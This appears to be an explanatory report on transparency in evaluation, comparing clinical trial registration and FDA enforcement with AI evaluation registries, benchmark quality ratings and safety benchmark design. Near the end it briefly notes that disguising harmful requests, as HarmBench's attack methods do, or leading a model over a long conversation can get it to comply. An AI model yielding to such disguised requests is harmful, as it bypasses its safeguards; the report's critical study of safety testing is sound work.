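Registration prevents switching only if somebody compares each published trial with its earlier plan. The COMPare project at Oxford tested whether journal editors, who had insisted on registration, were doing this. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) made the comparison for each new trial in five leading medical journals, all of which endorse CONSORT, a set of guidelines for reporting trials in full.

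*Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)* describes a project that checked 67 trials and found that 58 were misreported. Researchers had left out 354 outcomes that they had promised to report and added 357 new ones without saying so, or about five of each per trial. These totals combine primary and secondary outcomes, so they don't show how often a trial's primary outcome had changed.

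The original plan for a trial isn't always the best one. Turner and colleagues don't claim that the methods agreed with the FDA for the antidepressant trials were better than the alternatives. A team may also learn halfway through that a questionnaire doesn't work. But when a team changes its plan, readers can't allow for the extra chance of a lucky result unless the article mentions the change.

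Goldacre and colleagues sent journals a correction letter for every misreported trial and studied how editors and researchers responded. Correction letters are a slow remedy even when they work. They reach a journal's readers only if the editors who accepted the criticised article print them.

Later evidence suggests that mismatches remained common. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) examined late-stage trials published in high-impact journals in 2016 and the first half of 2017. In 74% of them, at least one result in the article differed from the registry. A single discrepancy may be trivial, and the figure doesn't show whether the article or the registry was right.

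### Who posts results, and what happens to those who don't

Missing results are easier to count than switched outcomes, but nobody knows exactly how many there are. In April 2026 the FDA said that results were missing for 29.6% of the trials that were past their deadline and very likely to fall under the law. TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* gives 21.5%, from an independent tracker. TranspariMED, which campaigns for open trial results, blames the difference on the wording of the law, because officials have to go through each trial's files to determine whether the law applies.

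The Good Men Project's *In a Long-Awaited Move, FDA Enforces Trial Result Transparency* gives a much higher figure of up to 59%, but this counts trials that missed the deadline, which would include those that posted late. So most sponsors probably report eventually, though many take longer than the law allows.

The University of Oxford's Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science keeps a running count of overdue trials on its website *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, which names each trial's sponsor, ranks sponsors and adds up the fines the US government could have imposed. The FDA doesn't publish such a count.

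On paper, those fines are large. The FDA first sends a preliminary notice asking the sponsor to correct the problem. If the sponsor doesn't, the FDA can send a formal Notice of Noncompliance, and a sponsor that still hasn't complied after 30 days can be fined up to $10,000 a day, according to the FDA. The agency can also go to court, and the government can withhold research grants.

The FDA rarely goes beyond a preliminary notice. It sent 232 of these in 13 years, but only eight formal notices between 2021 and April 2026 (Fierce Biotech, *FDA urges clinical trial sponsors to report the results of their studies*). It sent two more letters in October 2026, to the companies Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial*). The FDA has never fined anyone under this law, so a sponsor that ignored it ran little risk of a penalty. In March 2026,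 the agency counted more than 3,000 trials that seemed to lack required results.

But the few formal notices have mostly worked. Acceleron published the results of a trial of an abandoned cancer drug behind a paywall in 2019, but added them to the registry only after the FDA threatened it with a fine in 2021. Ocugen, whose dry-eye drug had missed its primary outcomes, received a notice in 2022 and sent in its data within the 30-day deadline, according to TechTarget's *FDA reminds sponsors, researchers to report clinical trial results*. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page shows a response letter for six of its eight cases and lists no penalties. UAEM, a campaign group that has petitioned the FDA to impose fines, also describes the notices as highly successful.

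This suggests that many sponsors fail to report because nobody asks them to. TranspariMED says that university researchers rarely hide results deliberately, but that writing up a failed treatment does nothing for their careers. A reminder might be enough for them, but it is less likely to work on a company that stands to lose sales.

On 30 March 2026 the FDA emailed reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, asking them to check whether they had complied. TranspariMED had recommended this approach and expects it to bring in hundreds of missing results. Christopher Morten of New York University, who led the petition for fines, worries that it will be "more symbolic than substantive". Holly Fernandez Lynch of the University of Pennsylvania wants the FDA to start issuing fines. Nicholas DeVito, a researcher at the Bennett Institute, thinks the reminders alone may scare people into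 reporting.

The reminders will provide weaker evidence on this dispute than they could have. Because the FDA wrote to so many sponsors at the same time, there may be no good comparison group, and a rise in reporting could also come from the press coverage or the fear of later fines. If the FDA had written to a random half of the sponsors first, it could have measured how much a reminder affects reporting.

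### Results that stay hidden

ClinicalTrials.gov had more than 500,000 entries in July 2024, and *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* notes that the legal duties don't apply to most of them. The law leaves out the earliest drug trials, studies of behavioural treatments and studies in which researchers only observe patients. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* reports that, as of October 2020, the universities had not posted results on the site for 1,468 completed trials, of which US law, as the tracker then applied it, covered four.

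Gaps in reporting can hide a drug's harms as well as its failure to work. SmithKline Beecham, now part of GlaxoSmithKline, concealed results showing that its antidepressant paroxetine did not help adolescents and increased suicidal thoughts and behaviour. Turner and colleagues included paroxetine among the 12 drugs they studied, but their comparison could not have revealed either problem because it covered only how well the drugs worked in adults.

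A complete entry can also describe a poor trial. Greenberg Traurig points out that the reporting rules place no requirements on how researchers design or run a study. A team could register a badly chosen outcome, measure it exactly as promised and post every number on time. Someone still has to judge, as a clearinghouse does, whether the outcome was worth measuring. The summary tables may not be enough for that, because outsiders can't use them to rerun the analysis, as FDA statisticians can with the raw data.

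Registration also depends on recording a study before its results exist. This is feasible for drug trials, which recruit patients over months or years and are hard to keep secret because they involve so many people. It is harder for AI tests, because a developer can run one privately and decide afterwards whether to register it.

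## Every Eval Ever and evaluation cards: registries of AI evaluation results

AI developers rarely announce their tests in advance, so anyone collecting the results has to start with what developers and outsiders have already published. The EvalEval Coalition, a network of more than 500 people who work on AI evaluation, gathers these results in a registry called Every Eval Ever, which stores them in a common format. The coalition's evaluation cards display the results beside a description of the benchmark and a list of what is missing. The registry opened in February 2026, and the paper on the cards followed in June.

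### What one score leaves out

Published MMLU scores for Meta's LLaMA 65B include both 63.7 and 48.8, and a reader who saw only one would have had no reason to doubt it. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difference to the harness, the software that puts questions to a model and marks its answers.

Results listed under the same model name may also come from different versions, since "GPT-4" may refer to any of several that OpenAI released. Testers also choose a temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, and a maximum length, which can cut off an answer before the model reaches its conclusion. An agent's results depend heavily on the scaffold, the software through which a model uses tools and works in steps. On CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce research results, switching from one scaffold to another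 substantially raised the accuracy of one version of Claude Opus and lowered that of another.

Even a familiar scoring rule can have several versions. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. Some researchers average the total error L over words, and others over tokens, the pieces of words that a model processes:

token perplexity = exp(L / number of tokens)

word perplexity = exp(L / number of words)

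For Llama-2-7B on the same text, the first formula gives 5.47 and the second gives 8.79. The model's predictions are identical in both cases, and the results differ only because the text has about 1.28 times as many tokens as words.

Batzner and colleagues also reran 14 tests from HELM, a benchmark suite from Stanford, on three models. On one reasoning test, the official records gave the Pythia model zeros because its answers were empty. In the rerun, it produced text and scored low, but above zero. The official zeros came from a fault in the original run, which a reader could discover only from the individual answers.

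### One record, field by field

To add a result to the registry, a contributor converts a log, a leaderboard or a table from a paper into a file with fixed fields. Software then checks that the required fields are present and have the right form. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) includes a typical record, for OpenAI's GPT-4o on a set of HELM tests.

| Field | What it records | Entry for GPT-4o |
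|---|---|---|
| Version and identifier | The edition of the format, and which run this is | Version 0.2.2, with a unique identifier |
| Source | Who published the result, and whether the record comes from a document or directly from a test run | CRFM, the Stanford centre behind HELM; a document |
| Evaluator's relationship | Whether the developer or an outsider ran the test | Third party |
| Evaluation software | The harness and its version | HELM, version unknown |
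| Model | Its name, version and developer, and the service that ran it | GPT-4o of 20 November 2024, OpenAI, service unknown |
| Results | Each benchmark, scoring rule and score | Six scores, including 0.713 on MMLU-Pro |
| Generation settings | Temperature, maximum length and similar choices | None given |
| Individual answers | An optional file of questions, answers and marks | None given |

The results field also gives the range of possible scores and whether higher is better. A score of 0.31 would be good on a test of toxic language, where lower is better, but poor on many coding tests. For MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, the scoring rule is "COT correct", the share of questions the model answers correctly after reasoning step by step.

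The cards' software splits this record into six results. It marks one, the mean score, as a summary so that nobody counts it as a separate test, and it groups the MMLU-Pro score with the MMLU-Pro scores that others have reported. It then adds a benchmark description that another program compiled from papers and code repositories with the help of a language model.

Each card can show up to four kinds of flag. The first lists any missing settings that are needed to rerun the test: temperature and maximum length, plus the test's plan and limits if the model worked as an agent. GPT-4o's MMLU-Pro score would get this flag because both temperature and maximum length are missing. The second gives the share of 28 documentation fields that are filled in for the benchmark. The third identifies who reported the result and which risks the benchmark carries, and the fourth appears when scores for the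 same model differ by more than 5%. The cards have no grades or pass marks.

All of this depends on matching names correctly, because sources spell the same model or benchmark in many ways. When Ghosh and colleagues checked samples of 200 names of each kind by hand, the software had correctly matched 98.3% of models and 86.7% of scoring rules, but only 77.4% of benchmarks. Wrongly merging two benchmarks creates a false disagreement, and wrongly splitting one hides the fact that two parties ran the same test. A similar mistake may explain one of the paper's examples of disagreement, MMLU-Pro scores of 20.9% and 61.8% for "Llama 3.2". Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two testers may have used different models.

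### What a blank means

The EvalEval Coalition publishes rules for the cards. If a developer hasn't published a score, the cell stays empty rather than showing an estimate. Every number must come with a citation to a document and a line reference. When a developer and an outsider have both tested a model on the same benchmark, the card shows the two results side by side without merging them. Readers can trace any overall figure to the records behind it and ask for corrections.

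The most ambitious rule is to treat gaps in reporting as data. The coalition writes that "Silence about a safety benchmark is itself information." This is true, but it's often unclear what a particular gap means.

A missing setting usually means that either the tester didn't report it or the registry didn't pick it up. This has to be the case for the length limit, since every run has one. A missing temperature could also mean that the model doesn't let users set it.

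A missing score has many more possible explanations. The test may need images when the model handles only text. Nobody may have run the test, or no suitable test may exist. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, a review of more than 200 safety evaluations, found none for several ethical and social risks. The developer may have published a score that nobody added to the registry. The developer may also have run the test, disliked the result and withheld it, which is the only one of these cases that counts as selective reporting.

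The last explanation becomes more likely as more developers run the test, even if they withhold the same share of bad results. Suppose a safety test applies to 100 models, a third of those tested do badly, and developers withhold 80% of the bad results and publish all other results. If they test 30 models, they get 10 bad results and withhold 8, so 8 of the registry's 78 blanks (about 10%) are withheld bad results. If they test 90 models, they get 30 bad results and withhold 24, so 24 of the 34 blanks (about 71%) are withheld bad results.

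The registry doesn't show how many developers ran a test privately. Turner's team could count the missing antidepressant trials because the FDA had a list of all the trials, but no such list exists for AI tests.

Other evidence can still make a particular blank suspicious. If a benchmark has five parts and the developer reports four, it probably ran the fifth. A blank can also be suspicious if the developer reported that test for earlier models or promised to run it in its safety framework. A dropped test has an innocent explanation if every model now gets full marks on it. Suspicion is stronger if outsiders run the missing test and the model does badly.

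Cost is a weak excuse for leaving out a simple test. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating the registry's roughly 230,000 evaluations would cost about $221,000 with a mid-priced model and $368,000 with an expensive one. That is about $1 to $1.60 per evaluation, assuming 1,000 short questions in each. Tests of agents cost far more, so leaving them out is easier to excuse.

### What the registry holds

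On 4 May 2026 the registry covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, in 31 reporting formats. About 71% of the records came from alphaXiv, a site for reading and discussing research papers, and another 12% from Hugging Face. Five companies developed 23 of the 24 most frequently tested systems, not counting human test-takers.

None of the 25 benchmarks with the most records in the collection is devoted to safety, although RewardBench has a safety component. Most of the others test knowledge, reasoning, coding or image understanding.

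In June 2026, the cards covered a smaller set of about 102,000 results from 30 organisations, for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Of the roughly 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed for a rerun. Maximum length was missing for 95.6% and temperature for 93.9%. For tests of agents, the plan and the limits were always missing. The median benchmark had 10.7% of its documentation fields filled in.

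These figures describe the registry's records, which may contain less than the original publications. Ghosh and colleagues argue that the gaps come from public reporting and would appear on any platform that used the same sources. But that is true only if the converters copy every setting a source gives. Several converters read leaderboard tables, so a temperature setting given in a paper's appendix may be missing from the record.

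The same doubt affects the comparison between developers and outsiders. For 180 model-benchmark pairs that both had reported, outsiders' records included an average of 16.6% of the basic settings, compared with 0.0% for developers' records. Developers may disclose less, but a figure of zero could also mean that the registry copies only developers' headline numbers.

The averaging method also matters. The service that ran the model is missing or unknown in about 99% of the registry's records, but the average is 73% if each of the 31 formats counts equally. A few big sources therefore account for much of the gap.

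Few results have an independent check. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, though this figure would be too high if the same benchmark was listed under several names. Several parties had reported scores for about 900 pairs, but most of these pairs had no scores that could be compared. The registry contained only 181 cases in which different organisations had used the same scoring rule, and in 94 of them (51.9%) the scores differed by more than 5%. Only 7.2% of the 900 or so pairs showed a difference that large, but that total includes the pairs without comparable scores.

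Some of these differences are probably due to chance. The 5% threshold is the same for every benchmark and ignores random variation, so on a 100-question test, six answers that differ by chance are enough to raise the flag. Chance is a less convincing explanation for larger gaps. For example, GPT-5's scores on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9% across three organisations.

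### Who reports what

Developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks, but 0.8% on safety benchmarks. Independent safety testing seems plentiful by this measure, but less so in system cards. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* identified who ran 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that developers had run 68% of them. The same few outside evaluators appeared in several developers' cards, and some received money from developers whose models they helped to evaluate.

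The two findings are compatible because the registry mostly collects results on public benchmarks, which anyone can run, while system cards also cover tests that developers design and keep private. A model can therefore have many independent scores on public safety benchmarks and none on the private tests that its developer relied on when deciding to release it.

Outside involvement doesn't rule out selective reporting either. Brundage and colleagues write that public information rarely shows whether negative findings have been softened or withheld. Developers who give evaluators access to confidential information can influence what the evaluators test, when they test it and what they publish. In a system card, a developer can quote an outside evaluator accurately but leave out that evaluator's most worrying result.

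An earlier study by members of the coalition examined social impacts, where some of the facts are available only to developers. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) scored 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, most of them from third parties, on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content.

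Developers' reports were sparse and often superficial, and their coverage of bias and environmental impact was shrinking. Third parties covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more widely and more rigorously. Part of the difference in rigour arises because the team accepted only peer-reviewed papers from third parties but included blog posts and press releases from developers. Some team members disclosed that they had worked on models or evaluations in the study.

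A blank is more informative on some subjects than on others. Outsiders can test a public model for bias if its developer doesn't, but they can't find out how much electricity its training used or what the data labellers earned. A blank on those subjects means that the developer hasn't disclosed the figure or never worked it out. Developers told the team in interviews that they give such disclosures low priority unless customers or regulators care about them. If so, many of the blanks come from indifference rather than concealment, and a legal requirement to disclose would probably fill a good number of them.

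### Forms to fill in, and models that are out of date

Another way to get fuller records is to give evaluators a form to fill in. STREAM is a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological dangers, and Audit Cards is a template for describing the circumstances of a third-party audit. *Evaluation Cards* classes both as partial reporting frameworks that don't include data from individual test runs. It also argues that filling in forms by hand duplicates work developers already do for system cards, and that few people have adopted such forms in the past.

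That is a good reason to extract existing data automatically. But software can't extract a setting that nobody wrote down, and the best time to ask for it is while the evaluator still has the test log. A format that harnesses fill in by themselves would combine the two approaches. Every Eval Ever already has converters for the logs of three common harnesses, and these logs contain far more settings than a leaderboard does.

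The need for a date and a model version is clearest in academic research. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched 112,303 records published between January 2022 and April 2026 and found 18,574 papers that evaluated language models. For each paper with enough data, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare the tested model with the best one publicly available at the time of the test. The index combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which GPT-5 scores 150.

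The median paper tested a model 10.45 points below the best, and the gap was growing by about 4 points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. Some researchers used an old model, and others used a cheaper version, such as GPT-4o-mini when GPT-4o was available.

The size of the gap depends heavily on when the tests took place, but only 18.4% of the papers whose full text the audit examined gave the date. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points, about a third of the headline figure. The gap may be smaller in these papers because researchers who report dates choose newer models, or because the estimated dates for the other papers are too late, which would make the models they tested look more outdated than they were.

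The audit also found that about 52.5% of abstracts stated their conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about the model tested. Among papers on reasoning models, which can work through a problem before answering, 21.2% of full texts and 2.2% of abstracts disclosed whether reasoning was on. A doctor who reads in such an abstract that "AI" fails at diagnosis can't tell whether the study tested a cheap model with reasoning switched off.

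Gringras and Salahshoor don't claim that newer models would have given different results, which would take new tests to show. They propose a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI and want journals and funders to enforce it. A registry could help in the meantime, but Every Eval Ever has the same weakness as the papers, because its format requires the date the record was created but not the date of the test.

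### What a registry can't enforce

Contributing to Every Eval Ever is voluntary. The automatic check tests whether a record is in the right format, but not whether its contents are true, and contributors themselves report whether the evaluator was independent. Nobody can alter a record once the registry has accepted it, and errors lead to a visible correction or retraction. A developer therefore cannot quietly remove an embarrassing score, but can choose not to submit it. A developer could also test ten variants of a model in private and submit a fully documented record of only the best one.

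The registry has gained influence so far by being useful. Drupal, an open-source website project, has chosen the registry's format for results from its own AI tests and changed its plans for extra fields to fit, according to its *Cross-project result envelope tracking*. Contributors can also send a result to Hugging Face, where it appears on the model's page with a link to the full record, according to the EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*. These uses give people a reason to document results they want others to see, but not those they would rather hide.

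*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that evaluators should also release a model's answer to every question. Its archive, OpenEval, has 10 million responses to 155,000 questions. With such data, outsiders can find faulty questions and check the scoring, as Batzner's team did with the empty answers. They still can't learn about a test whose results nobody released.

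Only a list of planned tests, made before they are run, would reveal those. The evaluation cards have a field for a link to such a plan, but it was empty for every benchmark in June 2026. The cards' designers leave planning decisions to separate systems. They intend to link to one of these, PREP-Eval, a proposed protocol for registering and reporting AI evaluations, once it is running. Researchers who study AI evaluations have already preregistered some of their own work, including the *Frontier Lag* audit and the literature review behind the cards.

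A useful registration for a safety evaluation would name the model version, the tests, the settings and the result that would count as dangerous. The evaluator would file it with an outside party before the first run and later report every test on the list. Readers could then tell whether a test was never planned or was planned but not reported. They could also spot outcome switching, as they can in medicine.

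There are serious objections. The cards' designers worry that asking evaluators for information they don't normally publish will put them off, as earlier forms did. A developer could also learn from a public plan which questions to train on. And people who probe a model for weaknesses have to follow up surprises, which they can't list in advance.

These objections limit what a plan should contain, but they don't rule out having one. The outsider can keep the plan sealed until the results are out. Evaluators can add tests as long as they label them as unplanned. To keep the work manageable, the rule could cover only the tests a developer will use to decide whether a model is safe to release.

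An outside evaluator can keep its questions secret so that a developer can't run the test first and register it afterwards. Somebody would need access to a developer's internal logs to check that it registered its own tests before running them.

Someone also has to make developers register. Medical journals could require registration because researchers need to publish in them, and the same requirement might work for the academic papers in the *Frontier Lag* audit. But AI companies publish system cards on their own websites, so the requirement would have to come from a regulator or customers large enough to insist on it.

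## BetterBench and the rating of AI safety benchmarks

A registry can show who ran a test and with what settings, but even a fully documented result is worth little if the test is poor. BetterBench, a project based at Stanford University, rates the quality of benchmarks. In 2024 it scored 24 of them, 16 for foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind chatbots) and eight for other AI systems, such as programs that play video games. The 24 included tests of social bias and truthfulness, and an early safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons.

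### How BetterBench scores a benchmark

Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) took the criteria in *BetterBench* from research on benchmarking in AI and other fields, and from interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers, researchers and users of AI. They kept only criteria that a benchmark's developer controls and that they and their interviewees agreed on. They left out anything that depends on context or that an outsider would struggle to check.

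The criteria cover a benchmark's life from design to maintenance. There are none for the last stage, retirement, because the team was rating benchmarks that were still in use. *What Makes a Good AI Benchmark?*, a shorter guide for policymakers by Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024), gives the number of criteria at each stage. These add up to 47, although both publications put the total at 46.

| Stage | Criteria | Example of what raters check | Average score in 2024, out of 15 |
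|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 14 | Whether experts in the subject took part | 10.8 |
| Implementation | 11 | Whether the code for running the test is available | 6.2 |
| Documentation | 19 | Whether the developers describe the test's limitations | 10.1 |
| Maintenance | 3 | Whether users have somewhere to report problems | 9.6 |

A benchmark gets 15 points for fully meeting a criterion, 10 for partly meeting it, 5 for mentioning the issue without dealing with it, and 0 for ignoring it. Raters skip criteria that don't apply. The average over the design criteria is the design score, and a usability score combines the other three stages:

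usability = (nᵢ × sᵢ + n_d × s_d + nₘ × sₘ) / (nᵢ + n_d + nₘ)

Here s is the average score for implementation (i), documentation (d) or maintenance (m), and n is the number of criteria that apply at that stage. The team considers an average of 10 or more reasonably good.

Documentation has more criteria than implementation and maintenance combined, so it makes up most of the usability score. Suppose a benchmark of harmful requests has perfect documentation (15), averages 5 on implementation and gets 0 for maintenance. Its usability score is (11 × 5 + 19 × 15 + 3 × 0) / 33, or 10.3. It counts as reasonably good even though its developers have done little to make it run and nobody answers bug reports.

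Before the main round, three members of the team scored the same benchmark to find criteria that they interpreted differently, and then clarified the scoring guidelines. At least two of them then reviewed each benchmark independently, using only what its developers had published, and agreed on a final score. They never needed a third reviewer to settle a disagreement. In describing its method, the team doesn't say how often reviewers agreed before discussion, so readers can't tell whether the criteria are clear or whether one reviewer in each pair tended to give way.

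Developers who disagree with a score can request a new assessment through the BetterBench website. To list a new benchmark, developers must complete the checklist themselves, justifying each answer in about a sentence and giving a page number or link as evidence.

The team also filled in the checklist for BetterBench itself, and the result shows how much a score can depend on the choice between "no" and "not applicable". It answered "not applicable" to seven of the 11 implementation items and "yes" to the other four. Most of the seven are reasonable, since BetterBench doesn't test models and so doesn't need, for example, code that connects to one. But the team also marked a script for reproducing the results as not applicable because it planned to publish the code later. It answered "yes" to an item about automatic checks of the code based on the same promise. If a "yes" is worth 15 points,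 BetterBench gets a perfect 15 for implementation. Scoring both items 0 until the code appeared would have lowered this to (3 × 15 + 2 × 0) / 5 = 9, which is below the team's own threshold.

### The first round and the database since

In the 2024 round, 17 of the 24 benchmarks had no easy-to-run script for reproducing their published results, and another four had one for only some of the results. Fourteen had no repeated runs of the same model and no measure of uncertainty, so readers can't tell whether a two-point difference between two models' scores on one of these benchmarks is real or due to chance.

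MMLU got the lowest usability score, 5.5 in the paper and 5.0 in the guide for policymakers. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, got 11.0 and 10.9. The AI company Anthropic had reported results on both when it announced its Claude 3 models, without mentioning the difference in quality. The UK's AI Safety Institute included both in its testing software. A low usability score means that users will find MMLU harder to run properly and its results harder to check, but it doesn't mean that the questions are bad.

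Reuel and colleagues called their BetterBench database a "living repository" and planned to keep adding benchmarks. Users can filter it by topic, including safety, and by a rating of one to three stars, and are promised an explanation of every score. In September 2026 its homepage still described 24 benchmarks and carried an invitation to meet the team at a 2024 conference. The database may be more up to date, but visitors have little reason to assume so.

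### What the checklist leaves out

BetterBench's raters check whether developers have defined what they are testing and explained how the questions relate to it, but not whether the explanation is right. A developer could define harmful advice carefully, publish all the code, and still count every reply containing "I'm sorry" as safe. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that judging construct validity would require specialists in each subject, and describe their criteria as a minimum standard.

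Reuel and colleagues also acknowledge that developers could game the rating. All criteria within a stage count equally, so a contact address adds as much to the score as a recent check that the code works. They reply that a benchmark with only the easy improvements is still better than one with none. This is true of a single benchmark, but someone choosing between two could pick the worse one because its developer had met more of the easy criteria.

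*Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) examines the construct validity of 445 benchmarks for language models. It finds problems with how developers define an ability, choose tasks to represent it and score the answers. Any of these problems can undermine claims based on the results.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks by the standards of engineering, where risk depends on both how likely a failure is and how much damage it does. Few of the benchmarks measured both. In 166 of them (79%), the main or only measure was the share of tests that a model passed or failed. On a pass-or-fail benchmark, a model that swears at the user in 2% of tests gets the same score as one that explains how to make a nerve agent in 2% of tests. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguished between more and less severe harms,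 and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale.

The review also found that 170 benchmarks (81%) tested only for dangers that researchers already understood, usually with prepared prompts, and that just two tested for unanticipated dangers. In 143 benchmarks (68%), each test was a single exchange, although a user may lead a model towards a harmful answer over a long conversation.

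These percentages are less exact than they look. Yu and colleagues read benchmarks in batches until new batches stopped revealing new kinds of problem, which happened after about 160 benchmarks, and continued to 210 to make sure. This method is good for finding what can go wrong with a benchmark but poor for measuring how often it does, and they describe the counts as indicative.

### From a refusal rate to a risk

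Yu and colleagues also show how a benchmark score might be turned into an estimate of risk. They multiply the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by the share of real queries in that category:

estimated exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries

On one benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku refused 80.6% of requests for sexual content and 84.8% of requests involving violence or extremism. In WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the two categories made up 5.93% and 0.79% of queries. The estimated exposure is therefore about 115 in 10,000 queries for sexual content and 12 in 10,000 for violence and extremism. Two refusal rates only four points apart correspond to a roughly tenfold difference in exposure. (One table in the paper swaps the two categories, but its full results have them this way round.)

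The calculation assumes that a model refuses real requests as often as it refuses the benchmark's prompts. That may be wrong, because test prompts are chosen to be harmful, while many real requests in the same category may be mild. Yu and colleagues point out that exposure also leaves out severity. One successful request for help with an attack could matter more than a hundred for erotica.

Their most complete example is a small benchmark of how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental health problems. It accounts for how common and how severe each problem is, and how many teenagers use each chatbot. For suicide attempts that resulted in injury, the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol as for Claude Sonnet 5, although both models gave inadequate responses in 12.5% of cases. Most of the difference comes from popularity, because the calculation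 assigns 59% of users to ChatGPT and 3% to Claude. The burden estimate would be useful to a health official deciding which company to contact first, but it would mislead a parent choosing a chatbot.

A language model graded the responses in this example, and its grades exactly matched an expert's on 77% of the 30 items the team checked. With so few items, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 59% to 88%, which is a wide range given that the result depends on these grades.

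The 77% is also the only agreement figure that Yu and colleagues give, and it doesn't concern their review of the 210 benchmarks. For that review, two team members coded ten items as a trial and discussed their differences. The whole team then divided up the benchmarks, and a second person checked each one. Someone who can see a colleague's answer is likely to agree with it more often than someone who starts from scratch, so this kind of check is better at catching careless mistakes than differences in interpretation.

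### Old code and one name for several measures

*AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 safety benchmarks released between 2018 and 2026. It records what each benchmark tests and how its developers define each measure, using fixed lists of terms for fields such as task type, but it does not grade the benchmarks' quality. Solanke is the only author and describes no second rater, so this paper also gives no rate of agreement between raters.

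Of the 195 benchmarks, 165 were in English only and 137 had code repositories that Solanke classed as stale. Unmaintained tests tend to stop running eventually because the software they rely on keeps changing. Still, old code may work, and developers have a good reason to leave a test unchanged if they want scores to be comparable from year to year. The shortage of other languages is harder to excuse, because a model that refuses a request in English may comply with it in another language.

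Solanke also found that developers use the same name for different measures. A "safety score" on one benchmark means the model never reveals forbidden information. On another it is an average of how safely the model treats different users, and on a third it is a weighted score for medical safety. Refusal rates are even easier to misread, because a high rate is good on a test of dangerous requests but bad on a test of harmless ones.

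The choice of measure can change the conclusion. If secrecy and helpfulness are scored separately, a model can get full marks for secrecy by refusing every request, or for helpfulness by answering every request. The benchmark NESSiE therefore pairs its tests and gives credit only if the model withholds information in one case and provides it in the other.

A benchmark can be widely cited without having been examined closely. AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, had more than 2,600 citations by the time of Solanke's study, although its developers had released it only as a preprint, without peer review. Peer review is a modest safeguard, since reviewers rarely run the code, but it is one of BetterBench's criteria.

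### Safety scores that follow ability

A well-documented benchmark may still measure a model's capability more than its safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capabilities and found that the two rose together on many of the benchmarks. A company could therefore build a more capable model, get a higher safety score and announce progress on safety, which is what the title refers to.

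If a test of truthfulness asks about common myths, for example, a model that knows more will do better without being any more honest.

A safety benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate with general capability. A more capable model may be better at recognising a disguised request for a weapon. Developers may also have put more safety training into their most capable models, in which case both scores would rise for different reasons. But if a benchmark ranks models in almost the same order as a general capability test, a buyer who has already seen the capability scores learns little from it.

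Yu and colleagues repeated the concern in 2026, but they reviewed how developers design benchmarks and didn't compare models' scores, so they could neither confirm nor refute the finding. The models that Ren's team tested are now more than two years old, and the correlation may be stronger or weaker in current ones. Checking would require running a range of recent models on both kinds of benchmark, ideally including pairs that differ only in their safety training, because a good safety benchmark should score them differently.

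### When a benchmark turns out to be defective

The most prominent recent cases of defective benchmarks come from coding. In SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, a model tries to fix a real software problem, and automatic tests check whether it has succeeded. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and SWE-bench Pro in July, and reported defects in both. Epoch AI, a research organisation that also reviews benchmarks, has labelled SWE-bench Verified "Flawed".

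OpenAI had a conflict of interest, because both benchmarks rank its models. A developer gains if it can blame the test for its model's mistakes, or discredit a ranking in which a competitor is ahead. But a developer may also be one of the few organisations with enough test runs to notice the defects. An auditor in this position can make its findings easier to trust by publishing every disputed question for outsiders to check.

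Safety tests can also leak into training data or have faulty scoring, and somebody has to read individual answers to find out. But defects in a coding test are easier to prove. If the automatic tests reject a program that works, an auditor can run the program and show that it does. An auditor can't settle in the same way whether a reply to a depressed user was harmful, and experts may disagree.

Defects are also easier to overlook in a safety test than in a coding test. Developers have a strong incentive to check a coding problem for faults when every model fails it, but a safety question that every model passes looks like good news, even if the scoring is too lenient to catch a bad answer. An audit of a safety benchmark should therefore examine passes at least as closely as failures.

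A label such as "flawed" or "saturated" also has to specify the version of the test. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench*, a database entry on a 400-item test of whether models refuse harmful requests, lists the test as saturated, which normally means that the best models score too close to the maximum to be told apart. But the entry uses results from runs that put each request to the model directly. The original HarmBench disguises the requests with 16 methods of attack, and a model that refuses every plain request may still comply with a disguised one.

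### Do ratings change how developers build benchmarks?

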